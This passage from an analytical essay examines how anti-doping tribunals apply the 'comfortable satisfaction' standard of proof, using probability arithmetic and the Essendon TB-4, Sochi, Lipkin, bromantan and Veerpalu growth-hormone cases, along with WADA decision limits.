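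Let *p* be the probability, after all the evidence, that the athlete committed the violation. Let C_F be the cost of a false finding and C_M the cost of a missed violation. If the panel finds against the athlete, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it clears the athlete, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the panel should find against the athlete when

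***p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)**

If a false finding and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If a false finding is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. In these terms, WADA's lower limit implies that a false finding is worse than a missed violation, and its upper limit implies that it isn't bad enough to require near-certainty.

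The two formulas fit together. The odds a panel needs to reach are simply C_F to C_M, so the likelihood ratio it needs is that cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds against the violation:

| Prior probability of a violation | Ratio needed if a false finding is 3 times as bad (75% threshold) | 4 times as bad (80%) | 9 times as bad (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 36 | 81 |
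| 1% | 297 | 396 | 891 |

The *Lipkin* panel was therefore right that heavier consequences, like improbability, can mean that the organisation needs more cogent evidence. An improbable allegation takes stronger evidence to bring a panel to the same level of conviction, but the required level of conviction itself rises when a false finding would do more harm. Since a standard of proof is a level of conviction, heavier consequences raise the standard, although the *Lipkin* panel said it does not change.

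This also helps explain why lawyers find it so hard to tell the two readings apart. A panel that demands a ratio of 81 may think the allegation has a prior probability of 10% and want to be 90% sure, or it may think the prior is a little under 5% and accept being 80% sure. Unless the arbitrators explain their reasoning, nobody can tell from the result which they had in mind.

One defense of the panel is that "comfortable satisfaction" describes a feeling, and a conscientious arbitrator needs stronger evidence to feel comfortable ending a career than issuing a reprimand. People probably do decide this way. But then only the name of the standard stays fixed, and the probability it requires varies with the stakes, as it would for the Romanova panel.

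A better defence starts from *Cesare*. Two panels might both think a violation 80% likely, one after hearing and questioning ten witnesses and the other after reading a file of second-hand statements. A new document could easily change the second panel's estimate. When the consequences are heavy, a panel can reasonably insist on fuller and better-tested evidence before deciding, without requiring a higher probability. On this view, the consequences affect how much the panel should know, and the standard of proof can stay the same. The *Lipkin* panel may have meant something like this, though in CAS's summary of its reasoning, the consequences affect how cogent the evidence must be in the same way as improbability does.

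Even if the threshold depends on the ratio between the harm of a false finding and the harm of a missed violation, it isn't obvious that graver charges should have a higher threshold, because both harms may grow. Missing an athlete's part in an organised scheme does more harm to rivals and to the sport than missing her careless use of a cold medicine. Suppose that in the minor case a false finding does 3 units of harm and a missed violation does 1, which gives a threshold of 75%. If the figures in the grave case are 12 and 4, the threshold is still 75%. If they are 12 and 2, it rises to about 86%. Hale made the same point in *Re B*, observing that the consequences are serious either way: a court may break up a family for nothing or leave a child with an abuser.

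A further difficulty is that a panel may not yet know how heavy the consequences will be when it decides whether a doping violation occurred, because the length of the ban depends on later findings about intention and fault. Halep's roxadustat violation could have led to a four-year ban, but she received nine months. If panels raised the standard whenever a four-year ban was possible, they would raise it in many cases that end in a shorter ban.

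### Should the standard have a number?

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported a survey that asked ten judges in his federal district in New York to express standards of proof as percentages. All ten put the ordinary civil standard at 50% or slightly more. Those who gave a figure for "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate standard in American law, put it between 60% and 75%. The nine who gave a figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt put it between 76% and 95%.

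A larger survey of federal judges, C. M. A. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982), produced averages of roughly 55% for the civil standard, 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 90% for the criminal standard. The judges' answers varied a lot, and they described what the words meant to them. Neither survey tested how sure judges were when they ruled.

The figure of 75% may not apply to comfortable satisfaction, because neither survey included CAS arbitrators and there seems to be no comparable survey of them. CAS arbitrators come from many legal systems, some of which don't have separate civil and criminal standards in the Anglo-American sense, so their answers might well vary more than those of ten judges in one American courthouse. Two CAS panels could be applying quite different standards under the same name without anyone knowing.

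That is the main argument for stating a number, and some experimental evidence suggests it would help. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors civil cases with the three standards expressed either in the usual legal definitions or as percentages (51%, 71% and 91%). Jurors given percentages found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, but among those given legal definitions, the standard had no reliable effect. Arbitrators are more experienced than mock jurors, but "comfortable satisfaction" is hardly clearer than the phrases in the experiment.

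Stating the standard as a number would also require rule-makers to say how much worse they think a false finding is than a missed violation. An 80% standard implies that a false finding is four times as bad, and athletes could then dispute that ratio. At present each panel decides the question for itself, usually without saying so, although it is a policy question in which arbitrators have no special expertise.

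The Canadian judges in *McDougall* adopted the view that decision-makers can understand "more likely than not" but not a probability of 60% or 70%. The mock jurors' response to a 71% standard is some evidence against this, because it shows that people can become stricter when the required probability rises. It does not show that they can tell 70% from 80% in a real case.

A more basic objection is that the inputs are mostly guesses. Laboratories can measure a test's false positive rate, but nobody has measured how often a coach like the one in Ahmed's case would invent a bribe. A panel that announced it was 82% sure, against a standard of 80%, would claim more precision than it had, and the losing side would appeal by disputing the two-point margin.

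A purely numerical standard would also permit findings that most people would think unjust. Suppose investigators prove that 17 of a squad's 20 members doped but can't tell which. Each member is 85% likely to be guilty, so an 80% standard would allow a panel to ban all 20, including the three who are innocent. The Romanova panel required proof that the individual athlete committed a specific violation, which prevents this outcome, and any numerical rule would need the same safeguard.

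If the panel's estimates are accurate, fewer than one in five athletes found guilty under an 80% standard will be innocent, not one in five as critics might claim. The chance of innocence is one in five only when a case just meets the standard, and most successful cases will be stronger than that. Panels would also make some false findings if the standard were not stated as a number.

The arguments against putting a number on the standard apply mainly to panels, which would have to calculate with it, and less to the body that writes the rule. To explain what "comfortable satisfaction" means, WADA could publish an indicative range of probabilities, or say how many times worse it considers a wrongful finding than a missed violation. Panels could still give their reasons in words. When a panel relies on the seriousness of a charge, its reasons would be more useful if it said whether it found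 the accusation hard to believe or feared the damage a mistake would do. An appeal panel could check the first reason against what is known about doping in that sport, and the second against the rules on sanctions.

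## How is a violation proved when there is no positive test?

Article 3.2 of the Code lets an anti-doping organisation prove a violation by "any reliable means", so a panel can ban an athlete who has never tested positive. The most useful evidence is often testimony from someone who saw the doping or heard the athlete admit it. Montgomery and Gaines lost because of another sprinter's testimony. USADA also relied heavily on witnesses in its 2012 case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who lost his seven Tour de France titles.

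CAS panels do not have to follow the common law's rules of evidence, although Davies (2013) suggests in *Doping in Sport* that they usually do so to make their decisions more credible. A common-law court normally excludes hearsay, which is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. A CAS panel can admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it.

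Sometimes no witness knows what the athlete took. The organisation then has to rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts that make a violation more likely without showing it directly. This happened with 34 Australian footballers who agreed they had received injections but disputed what was in the syringes. One tribunal cleared all of them in March 2015, but CAS banned them all in January 2016.

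### The injections at Essendon

Essendon is a Melbourne club in the Australian Football League (AFL), the top competition in Australian rules football. In November 2011 it hired a sports scientist, Stephen Dank, to run a supplements programme. In February 2012, 38 players signed forms consenting to injections of "Thymosin", weekly for six weeks and then monthly, to help them recover faster. According to the forms, the treatment complied with WADA's rules.

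Whether it did depended on which thymosin Dank used, because the name covers more than 27 substances. Athletes may use thymosin alpha, which boosts the immune system, but not thymosin beta-4 (TB-4), which helps damaged tissue to heal. It was not clear from the forms which one the players would get.

The club reported its own concerns, and the Australian Sports Anti-Doping Authority (ASADA) began investigating in February 2013. In November 2014 the AFL charged 34 players with using TB-4 between about January and September 2012. ASADA presented the case and did not allege that any player knew the drug was prohibited. A charge of use does not require that knowledge.

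### Three links in a chain

The league's tribunal consisted of two retired judges and a barrister, who heard the case over 17 days. According to the AFL Anti-Doping Tribunal's *In the Matter of an Alleged Violation of the AFL Anti-Doping Code* (2015), all sides agreed that ASADA had to establish three facts:

- TB-4 came from sources in China.
- A pharmacist, Nima Alavi, received it, prepared it for injection and supplied it to Dank for use at Essendon.
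- Dank injected each player with it.

The tribunal called these facts links in a chain, and said it had to be comfortably satisfied of every one.

ASADA's account began with Shane Charter, a biochemist who bought peptides (short chains of amino acids, such as TB-4) from a company in Shanghai. Neither Charter nor Alavi attended the hearing, and the tribunal could not compel them to attend. It had their statements to investigators, but the players' lawyers could not question either man, and the tribunal did not believe everything Charter had said.

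Emails, a bank transfer and statements from the Shanghai company's sales manager still persuaded the tribunal that Charter had bought a quarter of a gram of powder sold as TB-4 and arranged for it to go to Alavi. But the tribunal was not comfortably satisfied that the powder was TB-4. It concluded that no laboratory certificate had come with the powder, and John Vine, a scientist with more than 40 years' experience of drug analysis, testified that imported materials of this kind quite often differ from their labels.

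ASADA also alleged a second shipment, in February 2012. Alavi produced a certificate for that one, but it had no company name or date, and the molecular weight was wrong. The tribunal gave it no weight.

In May 2012 Alavi's technician had used a mass spectrometer, which measures the mass of molecules, to test what she believed was TB-4. An expert for ASADA thought the result clearly pointed to TB-4 and not to thymosin alpha. Vine agreed that it wasn't thymosin alpha but said that TB-4 was "a possibility, but it isn't a certainty, not by a long way". The tribunal accepted his view.

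The cyclist Mark French admitted injecting a product whose leaflet listed a prohibited steroid. In a 2005 award, CAS refused to treat his admission as proof that he had used the steroid, because nobody had shown that the product contained it and a sample had tested negative.

The tribunal also could not be comfortably satisfied that the vials from the pharmacy were for the club. ASADA said that Alavi had supplied Dank with 26 vials in January and 15 in May, but Dank had other businesses and was exploring a venture in Qatar. The tribunal had no record that Essendon had received, paid for or analysed any TB-4, and a court had refused to order Dank's companies to hand over their records.

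It never considered whether Dank had injected the players with TB-4, because that question depended on the other two. It cleared all 34 unanimously.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a case depends on three independent facts, each 80% likely. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A tribunal could be comfortably satisfied of each fact and still reach a conclusion that is barely more likely than not. The conclusion is much less likely than any single fact, although the AFL tribunal wrote that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. For the conclusion to be 80% likely, each fact would have to be about 93% likely.

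The links in a chain of inference are often not independent. If Alavi's statements support two of them, both may fail because he lied. If three facts are either all true or all false, and each is 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is also 80%. A tribunal therefore needs to ask how likely each link is if the earlier ones are true, and then consider the conclusion as a whole.

A chain can also make a case look weaker than it is if it includes an unnecessary link. Dank might have got TB-4 from someone other than Charter and Alavi. Suppose the evidence makes it 50% likely that he got it through them and 35% likely that he got it only from somewhere else. Then it is 85% likely that he had it, but a tribunal that insists on the first route will count only the 50%. The AFL tribunal insisted on that route, as all the parties had told it to.

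### WADA's cable

WADA appealed, and CAS reheard the case from the start in Sydney in November 2015. In its written brief, WADA still accepted that it had to prove the pharmacy's role. By the hearing, its lawyers preferred to describe the evidence as strands in a cable, which together can hold a weight that none could hold alone. Both images come from a classic treatise by the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore.

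In *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Thomas Bellchambers et al*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) panel accepted the change of approach but warned that a metaphor could not replace evaluating the evidence. It held that WADA had to show that Dank had the TB-4 and gave it to the players, but did not have to show where it came from or rule out every innocent possibility. The AFL had relied on the *Montgomery* panel's remark that the choice between the criminal standard and comfortable satisfaction made little difference, but the CAS panel held that the remark was specific to that case.

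The panel listed sixteen strands of evidence. Some concerned Dank's plans. A separate Australian tribunal had found that Dank gave TB-4 to a rugby league player, Sandor Earl, before Dank joined Essendon, though that decision was under appeal. In August 2011 Dank texted a colleague that thymosin would be "a vital cornerstone next year". Charter, who had a note of the conversation, said that Dank had asked him specifically for TB-4.

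Other evidence connected the players to the programme. All had signed the consent form and admitted that Dank injected them. Six said he had told them the substance was thymosin, and two had seen that word on the vials. The faster recovery promised on the form fitted TB-4 better than thymosin alpha. In April 2013 Dank told a journalist that he had used TB-4 on the players, though he tried to retract this after learning that TB-4 was prohibited.

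There was also a good deal of secrecy. Dank and his colleague agreed to describe the substances as amino acids and "leave peptides out". The club doctor complained in January 2012 that he hadn't known about injections given the previous week, and the panel found that he did not know about the later thymosin injections either. None of the players tested that season declared thymosin on his doping control form.

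The panel even mentioned that Essendon had won eight of its first nine games, but called this "a barely visible thread". It was right to give this almost no weight, because football teams have good runs for many other reasons.

### How many strands were there?

Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, as the likelihood ratios from the previous section show. Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and there are four independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. Any one of them alone would raise the probability to 25%. Together they multiply the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which gives 9 to 1, or 90%.

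But if two of the four pieces of evidence merely repeat the other two, the odds rise only ninefold, to 1 to 1. That is a probability of 50%, which is far too low to prove a violation.

Some of the Essendon evidence overlaps. The consent forms, the players' recollections and probably the labels all depended on what Dank called the substance, so six players who had heard the same claim from him were not independent witnesses to what was in the syringe. If he told everyone that it was thymosin, all of this evidence would exist whichever thymosin he used, and even if the vials contained something else.

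The evidence of secrecy overlaps too, and it has a possible innocent explanation. One player told ASADA that the club didn't want other teams to find out about the programme. The panel was unconvinced, because it saw no reason to hide something clearly lawful. But a club that believes it has found a legal advantage has a reason to hide it from rivals, though not from its own doctor.

Better evidence of TB-4 came from Charter's note, the earlier treatment of Earl, the intended effect on recovery and Dank's interview. In the interview, Dank apparently did not know he was admitting to anything prohibited. This makes the admission look candid, although he could have confused two substances with similar names.

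New expert evidence also helped WADA. James Cox, who had not testified before the AFL tribunal, persuaded the panel that the substance Alavi's technician tested was TB-4. Vine ended up agreeing for practical purposes, with the experts differing only over whether the certainty was 99% or 97–98%. The evidence showed that TB-4 was available from a pharmacist who supplied Dank, though it did not prove that the vials had gone to Essendon. That availability made it harder to believe that Dank had promised players the benefits of TB-4 and injected them with something else.

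### A urine test that did not help

WADA also brought new scientific evidence about the players themselves. Mario Thevis, a professor at the anti-doping laboratory in Cologne, had developed a urine test for TB-4. He compared the Essendon samples with samples from 54 other AFL players and more than 122 German sports students. One Essendon player's sample, taken after a match in July 2012, had a raised level of TB-4.

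The difficulty was that the human body makes TB-4 naturally. Experts for the players suggested that hard exercise, an injury or an injection of blood platelets could have raised the level, and the players' statisticians said the level wasn't unusual. An expert for WADA disagreed on both points but could not exclude a natural cause. Both sides' experts accepted that the research was at an early stage, and some of the relevant studies had used mice.

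WADA conceded in its closing argument that the panel could not find against the players on the scientific or statistical evidence. The panel agreed that neither incriminated any of them. The panel therefore based its decision on the circumstantial evidence, although the laboratory analysis of the pharmacy's product helped to identify the drug.

### All the players, or only some?

By the end of the appeal, the AFL's lawyer accepted that it was hard to avoid inferring that Dank had given TB-4 to some players, but argued that this did not prove that any particular player had used it. The panel replied that Dank had designed the programme for the whole team and had no reason to leave anyone out. In April 2012 Dank texted the head coach that all injections were "completed for the week". In July he reminded one player, "You forgot your Thymosin", and the player answered that he had already had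 it.

Many players remembered the injections as irregular. The panel gave these recollections little weight because the players had kept no records and ASADA first interviewed them months after the season, when news reports had already mentioned TB-4. WADA needed to prove only one injection of TB-4 for each player.

Two of the three arbitrators were comfortably satisfied that all 34 had used it. The third agreed about most of them but not about "several players". The award does not name the dissenting arbitrator or those players.

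Such a split can arise even if the arbitrators apply the same standard to every player. Suppose it is 90% likely that Dank used TB-4 in the programme and, if he did, 90% likely that a typical player received at least one injection of it. The case against that player is then 81% likely to be true. If the evidence points to fewer injections for another player, the chance that he received TB-4 might be only 70%, which makes the case against him 63% likely to be true. If comfortable satisfaction means about 80%, the first player loses and the second should win.

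Both calculations depend on the same premise, that Dank used TB-4 at all, and give it a 90% chance of being true. If the panel was wrong about that, it was wrong about all 34 players. Each extra defendant added another ban that would be wrongful if the premise was false, but did not make the premise any more likely to be true.

The panel imposed two-year bans from 31 March 2015 and gave the players credit for provisional suspensions. Most of the bans ended in November 2016, so players still in the league missed the 2016 season. The panel did not find that the players knew the drug was prohibited, but it refused to reduce the bans because none of them had looked up thymosin or asked the club doctor about it. ASADA's chief executive had earlier suggested that the players might deserve a reduction of up to half.

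### Why did the two tribunals disagree?

By the time of the appeal, the method and some of the evidence had changed. The Conversation's *The pomp in circumstance* described the appeal as a second look at essentially the same evidence, under the same standard, in the hope of a different result. If that description were complete, it would suggest that comfortable satisfaction means whatever a panel wants it to mean.

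The change of method probably mattered most. The AFL tribunal stopped before it reached the injections, where the CAS panel preferred to start. CAS was right about the law, since a charge of use does not require proof of where a drug came from. Like CAS, the AFL tribunal said that the cumulative weight of the facts was what mattered, but it applied that principle within each link.

Even if the AFL tribunal had weighed all the evidence together, it might still have found it too weak. The tribunal thought the players' memories of the vials were too uncertain, doubted what Dank had told them and was not satisfied that anyone had identified the drug. The CAS panel had Cox's testimony on the drug and heard oral evidence from the club doctor and seven players.

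The two tribunals also disagreed about the lack of Essendon records. The AFL tribunal considered it a critical weakness in ASADA's case, while CAS thought it suggested a wish for secrecy and counted it against the players. Neither conclusion seems very strong. A secret doping programme would probably leave few records, but so would a badly run legal one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of doping is not much above 1. The main effect of the missing records was that the tribunals could not use them to check other evidence.

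The split within the CAS panel is the clearest sign of looseness in the standard. Unlike Halep's two panels, these three arbitrators had considered the same evidence, but still disagreed about several players. The disagreement was limited, since all three were satisfied about the other players, but the players in dispute faced a two-year ban.

Critics objected to the ruling on similar grounds. In LawInSport's *Applying team sanctions for doping*, the lawyer James Bunting quotes one who called it "a series of suppositions" and others who objected to a "one size fits all" approach that used six players' evidence against 34. Bunting replied that they had overlooked the totality of the circumstances, and that the players received two-year bans largely because they had not testified about their individual situations.

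The first criticism goes too far, because circumstantial evidence can be strong and the panel had a lot of it. The second is stronger. Bunting's reply is more convincing on the length of the bans, where the players had to prove that they were not significantly at fault, than on the violation itself, where WADA had the burden of proof. It also leaves out the seven players who did testify, at the panel's request. The other players' silence could not make up for gaps in WADA's evidence, though it could leave that evidence unanswered.

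### When investigators can't compel evidence

Both Essendon tribunals had to decide what to do about people who would not testify. WADA could not make Dank, Charter or Alavi attend the CAS hearing. The players argued that the three men's statements should count for little, since nobody could cross-examine them. WADA pointed out that their absence hurt its own case too, because a written statement has less impact than testimony given in person.

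The panel admitted the statements but treated them with caution, especially when a witness was serving his own interests, and gave more weight to texts and emails from the time. This was sensible because Dank had no investigation to worry about when he texted the coach in April 2012, whereas Charter and Alavi were themselves under investigation when they gave their statements.

An organisation may be missing evidence because it lacks the legal powers to obtain it, but that does not establish what the evidence would have shown. Dank's company records might have proved that the vials went to Essendon or that they went to Qatar. If the organisation tried to get the records and failed, a panel should neither hold their absence against it nor assume that they would have helped its case.

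### The Sochi appeals

The IOC faced the same problem on a larger scale after the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. It concluded that Russian officials had run a scheme to swap athletes' urine samples for clean ones. It sanctioned 43 Russian athletes, and all but one appealed, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). CAS held a joint hearing for 39 of them in Geneva in January 2018.

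On 1 February, CAS upheld 28 of the appeals in full, lifting those athletes' sanctions and reinstating their Sochi results. It upheld the other 11 in part, confirming that the athletes had committed violations but replacing their lifetime Olympic bans with exclusion from the 2018 Games. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) said when it announced the results that its panels had no mandate to decide generally whether an organised scheme existed, and had to assess the evidence against each athlete.

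In April, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) published reasons that explain how this worked in two cases. To find against the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov, the panel had to be comfortably satisfied that he was "personally and knowingly implicated" in particular acts that helped others to swap his urine, not just that a general scheme existed.

The IOC met this test with laboratory evidence. Zubkov's samples contained more salt than a human body can produce in urine, but DNA analysis confirmed that the urine was his. He had no concrete and plausible explanation. The panel inferred, without needing an eyewitness, that he had provided clean urine before the Games. It also inferred that somebody had later put that urine in place of his Olympic samples and added salt to hide the swap.

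The cross-country skier Alexander Legkov won his appeal. The panel found no direct evidence that he had committed a violation and thought the circumstantial evidence was too weak to make up for this. The standard of proof was the same for both men, but Zubkov's own samples pointed to an act that he must have taken part in.

The IOC accepted the 11 confirmed violations but regretted that the panels had not taken the proven manipulation into account in the other 28 cases (RTÉ, *CAS clears 28 banned Russian athletes*). WADA (2018) also objected, saying that all 39 athletes had been part of Russia's systemic doping programme.

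They had a point, because proof of a scheme makes it more likely that any given member of the team took part. But if the scheme raised the probability to 50% for every athlete, a panel that wanted to be 80% sure would still need individual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Salt at an impossible level easily meets this requirement, provided that the measurement is right and the salt could not have got in any other way. Without individual evidence, the panel would have to treat every athlete alike, including any whom the officials had left out of the scheme.

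The Essendon panel, by contrast, relied heavily on the design of a team programme. But every Essendon player admitted receiving injections from the man who ran it, and the charge was use of a substance, which does not require knowledge. The Sochi panels required knowing participation because they had to decide whether an athlete was responsible for a swap that other people had carried out. These differences reasonably explain the two approaches, but they don't fully answer the doubts about the "several players" at Essendon, because proving that a player received injections does not prove that they contained TB-4.

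The IOC's lack of legal powers did not change these results. The *Romanova* panel's allowance for that lack is a reason to accept inferences like the one about Zubkov's clean urine. But an inference has to start from some fact about the athlete, and the available facts about Legkov were not strong enough.

### Lipkin

WADA had better evidence against an individual athlete in *Lipkin*, the 2022 case of a Russian canoeist. A laboratory's initial screening had detected signs of prohibited drugs, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) lists in its summary as the steroids trenbolone, metenolone and oxandrolone. But there was no confirmation test, which a laboratory needs before it can report a positive result. WADA therefore could not rely on the usual proof of presence, so it charged him with use. CAS found the screening data sufficient when combined with proof of a cover-up.

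In Legkov's case, no evidence of this kind linked him to a drug or a sample swap. Lipkin's screening data came from his own sample, so WADA did not have to infer his doping from his team membership. And because he was charged with using a substance, WADA did not have to show that he knew what he was taking or knew about the cover-up.

The two kinds of evidence were not entirely independent, however. A cover-up suggests that officials believed the screening result, and it explains why there was no confirmation test. But officials who trusted a false positive would have hidden it too. The cover-up therefore makes it less likely that someone later misread innocent data, but it does little to rule out an error in the original test. The strength of the case still depended largely on how often such a screening test gives a false positive.

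## What happens when the science behind a threshold is disputed?

The difference between belief and fact that mattered in *Lipkin* had also mattered in the 1996 Atlanta award, which later panels identified as the source of the phrase "comfortable satisfaction". Andrei Korneev and Zakhar Gouliev had tested positive for bromantan, a drug produced for the Russian military. By the time CAS heard their appeals, nobody disputed that they had used it, and the question was whether it was a stimulant.

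This mattered because bromantan was not among the some 11,000 drugs and mixtures that the IOC prohibited by name, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians Fume as 3rd Olympian Disqualified*. The rules also covered "related substances", so the IOC had to show that bromantan belonged with the stimulants.

The circumstances looked bad for the athletes. Russians had apparently used bromantan undetected at the 1988 and 1992 Olympics, and the IOC's medical commission learned of it only in June 1996, after a Russian athlete in Canada admitted taking it. Korneev and Gouliev declared vitamins but not bromantan when they gave their samples, and they kept denying its use after the laboratory found it. The Independent described an IAAF letter suggesting that the drug's developers had meant it to act as both a steroid and a stimulant and to confound testing.

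According to Doping.nl's summary, the panel agreed that the circumstances would naturally raise suspicion, but held that they could show only what users believed about bromantan, not its actual chemical composition and qualities. If a swimmer hides pills because his coach told him they were steroids, his secrecy is good evidence of what the coach said, but the pills could still be chalk.

The panel perhaps put this too strongly. People who have taken a drug for years, or who got it from its makers, may know something about its effects, so their behaviour can be weak evidence of what it does. But athletes would also hide a harmless drug if they thought it worked.

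The only remaining evidence was the scientific literature, which was scarce and entirely in Russian. A scientist reading it could reasonably have concluded that bromantan had stimulant qualities, and the panel referred to "the probability" that the drug could be classified as a stimulant. It urged the Russian Olympic Committee to stop the drug's use at once. Even so, on 4 August the panel set aside the disqualifications, a week after the IOC had imposed them. The Associated Press reported that the court had given the athletes "the benefit of the doubt" (*Russian Athletes Reinstated*, Roanoke Times, 1996).

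If "probability" meant more likely than not, the IOC would have won under the ordinary civil standard. The case therefore shows the effect of comfortable satisfaction better than *De Bruin* or *Montgomery*, where the panels said a stricter standard would have produced the same result. Sports bodies later treated bromantan as prohibited. In 2016 the International Military Sports Council banned a Russian pentathlete for four years over it, according to Doping.nl's *CAS 2017/A/4944 Yulia Naumova v. International Military Sports Council (CISM)*. That doesn't make the 1996 decision wrong, because the panel had to decide on the science available that week.

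### Two ways to set a limit

When a drug is prohibited only above a threshold, the laboratory has to allow for error in its own measurement. It does this with a guard band, a margin that WADA adds to the threshold to get the decision limit:

**decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × *u***

Here *u* is the largest standard uncertainty (roughly, the typical size of a measurement error) that WADA allows a laboratory at the threshold. The technical document TD2022DL sets these limits, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists it with the date 1 January 2026.

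Salbutamol is an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses. Its threshold is 1.0 microgram per millilitre of urine, and *u* is 0.10. The formula gives 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.10, or 1.1645. WADA rounds limits up to the second significant figure, so the decision limit is 1.2. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* traces this rounding practice to a clarification in the 2019 edition.

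Suppose an athlete's urine contains exactly 1.0 microgram per millilitre, and measurement errors follow the usual bell curve. The laboratory would get a reading above 1.1645 about 5% of the time. Rounding the cutoff up to 1.2 reduces this to about 2%. If the true concentration is 0.9, the chance of a reading above 1.2 is only about 1 in 740. Rule-makers could add a similar margin, called a guard band, to any measured threshold, including a score on a test of an AI model. But a guard band deals only with measurement error, and WADA still has to justify setting the threshold at 1.0.

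Growth hormone needs a different kind of limit because the body makes it naturally, but athletes may not take any of the synthetic version. A laboratory could measure a sample perfectly and still not know where the hormone came from. WADA therefore looks at the range of values in athletes presumed to be clean and sets the limit where almost none of them would exceed it.

Böhning, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Exact statistical calculation of the uncertainty term in the decision limits*, explain the calculation for a test that combines two blood markers of growth hormone. WADA wants no more than one clean athlete in 10,000 to exceed the limit. If clean athletes' scores follow a bell curve, this means:

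**limit = mean + 3.72 × standard deviation**

But researchers have to estimate the mean and the standard deviation from a sample of *n* athletes. If they happen to underestimate either, the limit may be too low and too many clean athletes will test positive. So they add a margin that makes them 95% confident that the limit is high enough. It changes the multiplier from 3.72 to approximately:

**3.72 + 1.65 × √((1 + 3.72²/2) / *n*)**

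The multiplier is 3.87 with 1,000 athletes and 4.38 with 50 (4.51 by a more exact method). Without any margin, a limit based on 50 athletes could easily be 0.4 standard deviations too low, and four or five clean athletes in 10,000, instead of one, would then exceed it.

Raising the limit protects clean athletes but lets more users of the hormone go undetected. Böhning and colleagues could not say how many more, because that would require scores from athletes known to have taken it.

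### Veerpalu

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave a blood sample on 29 January 2011. A laboratory in Cologne reported that it contained synthetic growth hormone. He retired on 23 February. In August a panel of the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years, saying that it was in no position to review a method that WADA had approved.

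The laboratory had used a different test from the one Böhning and colleagues describe. A laboratory can learn little from the total amount of growth hormone in the blood, because the body releases it in about ten pulses a day and the level can vary 500-fold. Natural growth hormone is a mixture of several molecular forms in fairly stable proportions, whereas synthetic growth hormone has only one form. The laboratory therefore measures the ratio of that form to the others.

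The test uses two kits with different antibodies. For men in 2011, the limit was a ratio of 1.81 on Kit 1 and 1.68 on Kit 2, and the A and B samples each had to exceed both limits. Veerpalu's A sample gave 2.62 on Kit 1 and 3.07 on Kit 2, and his B sample gave 2.73 and 2.00.

Veerpalu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and in *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, the panel considered the laboratory's work separately from the science behind the test. The rules presumed that an accredited laboratory had followed its procedures, but the panel did not presume that the test itself was scientifically sound. The federation had to prove that to the panel's comfortable satisfaction.

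The panel found for FIS on the validity of the test. It accepted that injecting synthetic hormone changes the ratio, and noted that a peer-reviewed article had described the method. It thought exercise might raise the ratio somewhat, but not enough to undermine the test generally. It also rejected Veerpalu's complaints about the laboratory's accreditation and the handling of his sample.

FIS failed on the limits. WADA claimed that they gave the test a specificity of 99.99%, meaning that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would test positive. Neither side questioned that target, so the panel considered only whether FIS had proved that the limits met it. WADA had calculated them from a study in 2009 and checked them in two more:

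| Study | Men's samples for Kit 1 | Men's samples for Kit 2 | Type of curve used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, to set the limits | 154 | 165 | Lognormal |
| 2009–10, to check them | 711 new | 38 new | Gamma |
| 2010–11, to check them again | 1,297 | 352 | Gamma |

The limits were based on far fewer men than the first row suggests. In 2009, WADA had divided the athletes into "Caucasian" and "African" groups and found that it could not combine them, because the African group tended to have higher ratios. It cautiously adopted the higher limits for everyone, but they came from just 45 men for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2. When WADA published the limits in June 2010, it still had only 142 relevant men's samples for Kit 2 from the two studies it had completed.

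A one-in-10,000 value is unlikely to appear among 48 people, so WADA had to fit a mathematical curve to the ratios it had and extend it into a range where it had no data. The choice of curve matters a great deal, because two curves can fit most of the data about equally well and still give quite different answers at the extreme.

In 2009 both a lognormal and a gamma curve fitted the data, and WADA chose the lognormal because it gave a higher limit. The lognormal curve fitted the data from the later studies badly, so WADA switched to the gamma. The panel accepted that the fit was bad, but it thought the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits from the later data, and that the natural pattern of ratios among athletes should not change between studies. It was therefore unwilling to treat the later studies as simple confirmation of the first.

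FIS weakened its case further by explaining this late and inconsistently. Osquel Barroso, a senior science manager at WADA, had stated that the published limits came from a lognormal curve, and another expert had testified that the large later dataset also fitted a lognormal curve. FIS disclosed the change to a gamma curve only in December 2012, six months after the hearing, when it answered the panel's second set of questions. The panel did not think that FIS or WADA had tried to mislead it, but FIS had not shown that any outside scientists had reviewed the calculations.

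The panel also could not tell which samples WADA had left out of its studies, or why. In 2010–11 WADA excluded seven samples because they were suspicious, came from known users or had reached the laboratory in critical condition. Excluding known users from a study of clean athletes is reasonable. But leaving out high values merely because they are high lowers the limit, and the next clean athlete with a high value will appear to have doped.

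The panel concluded that the limit for Kit 2, and possibly the one for Kit 1, was unreliable. It could not reasonably rule out that Veerpalu's B sample was really negative on Kit 2, so it overturned the ban despite seeing "many factors" that suggested he had used the hormone. FIS argued that he had in effect admitted using it, citing his retirement, his delay in asking for analysis of the B sample and text messages from an Estonian ski official. The panel said that only unequivocal conduct could amount to an admission, and found nothing close to it.

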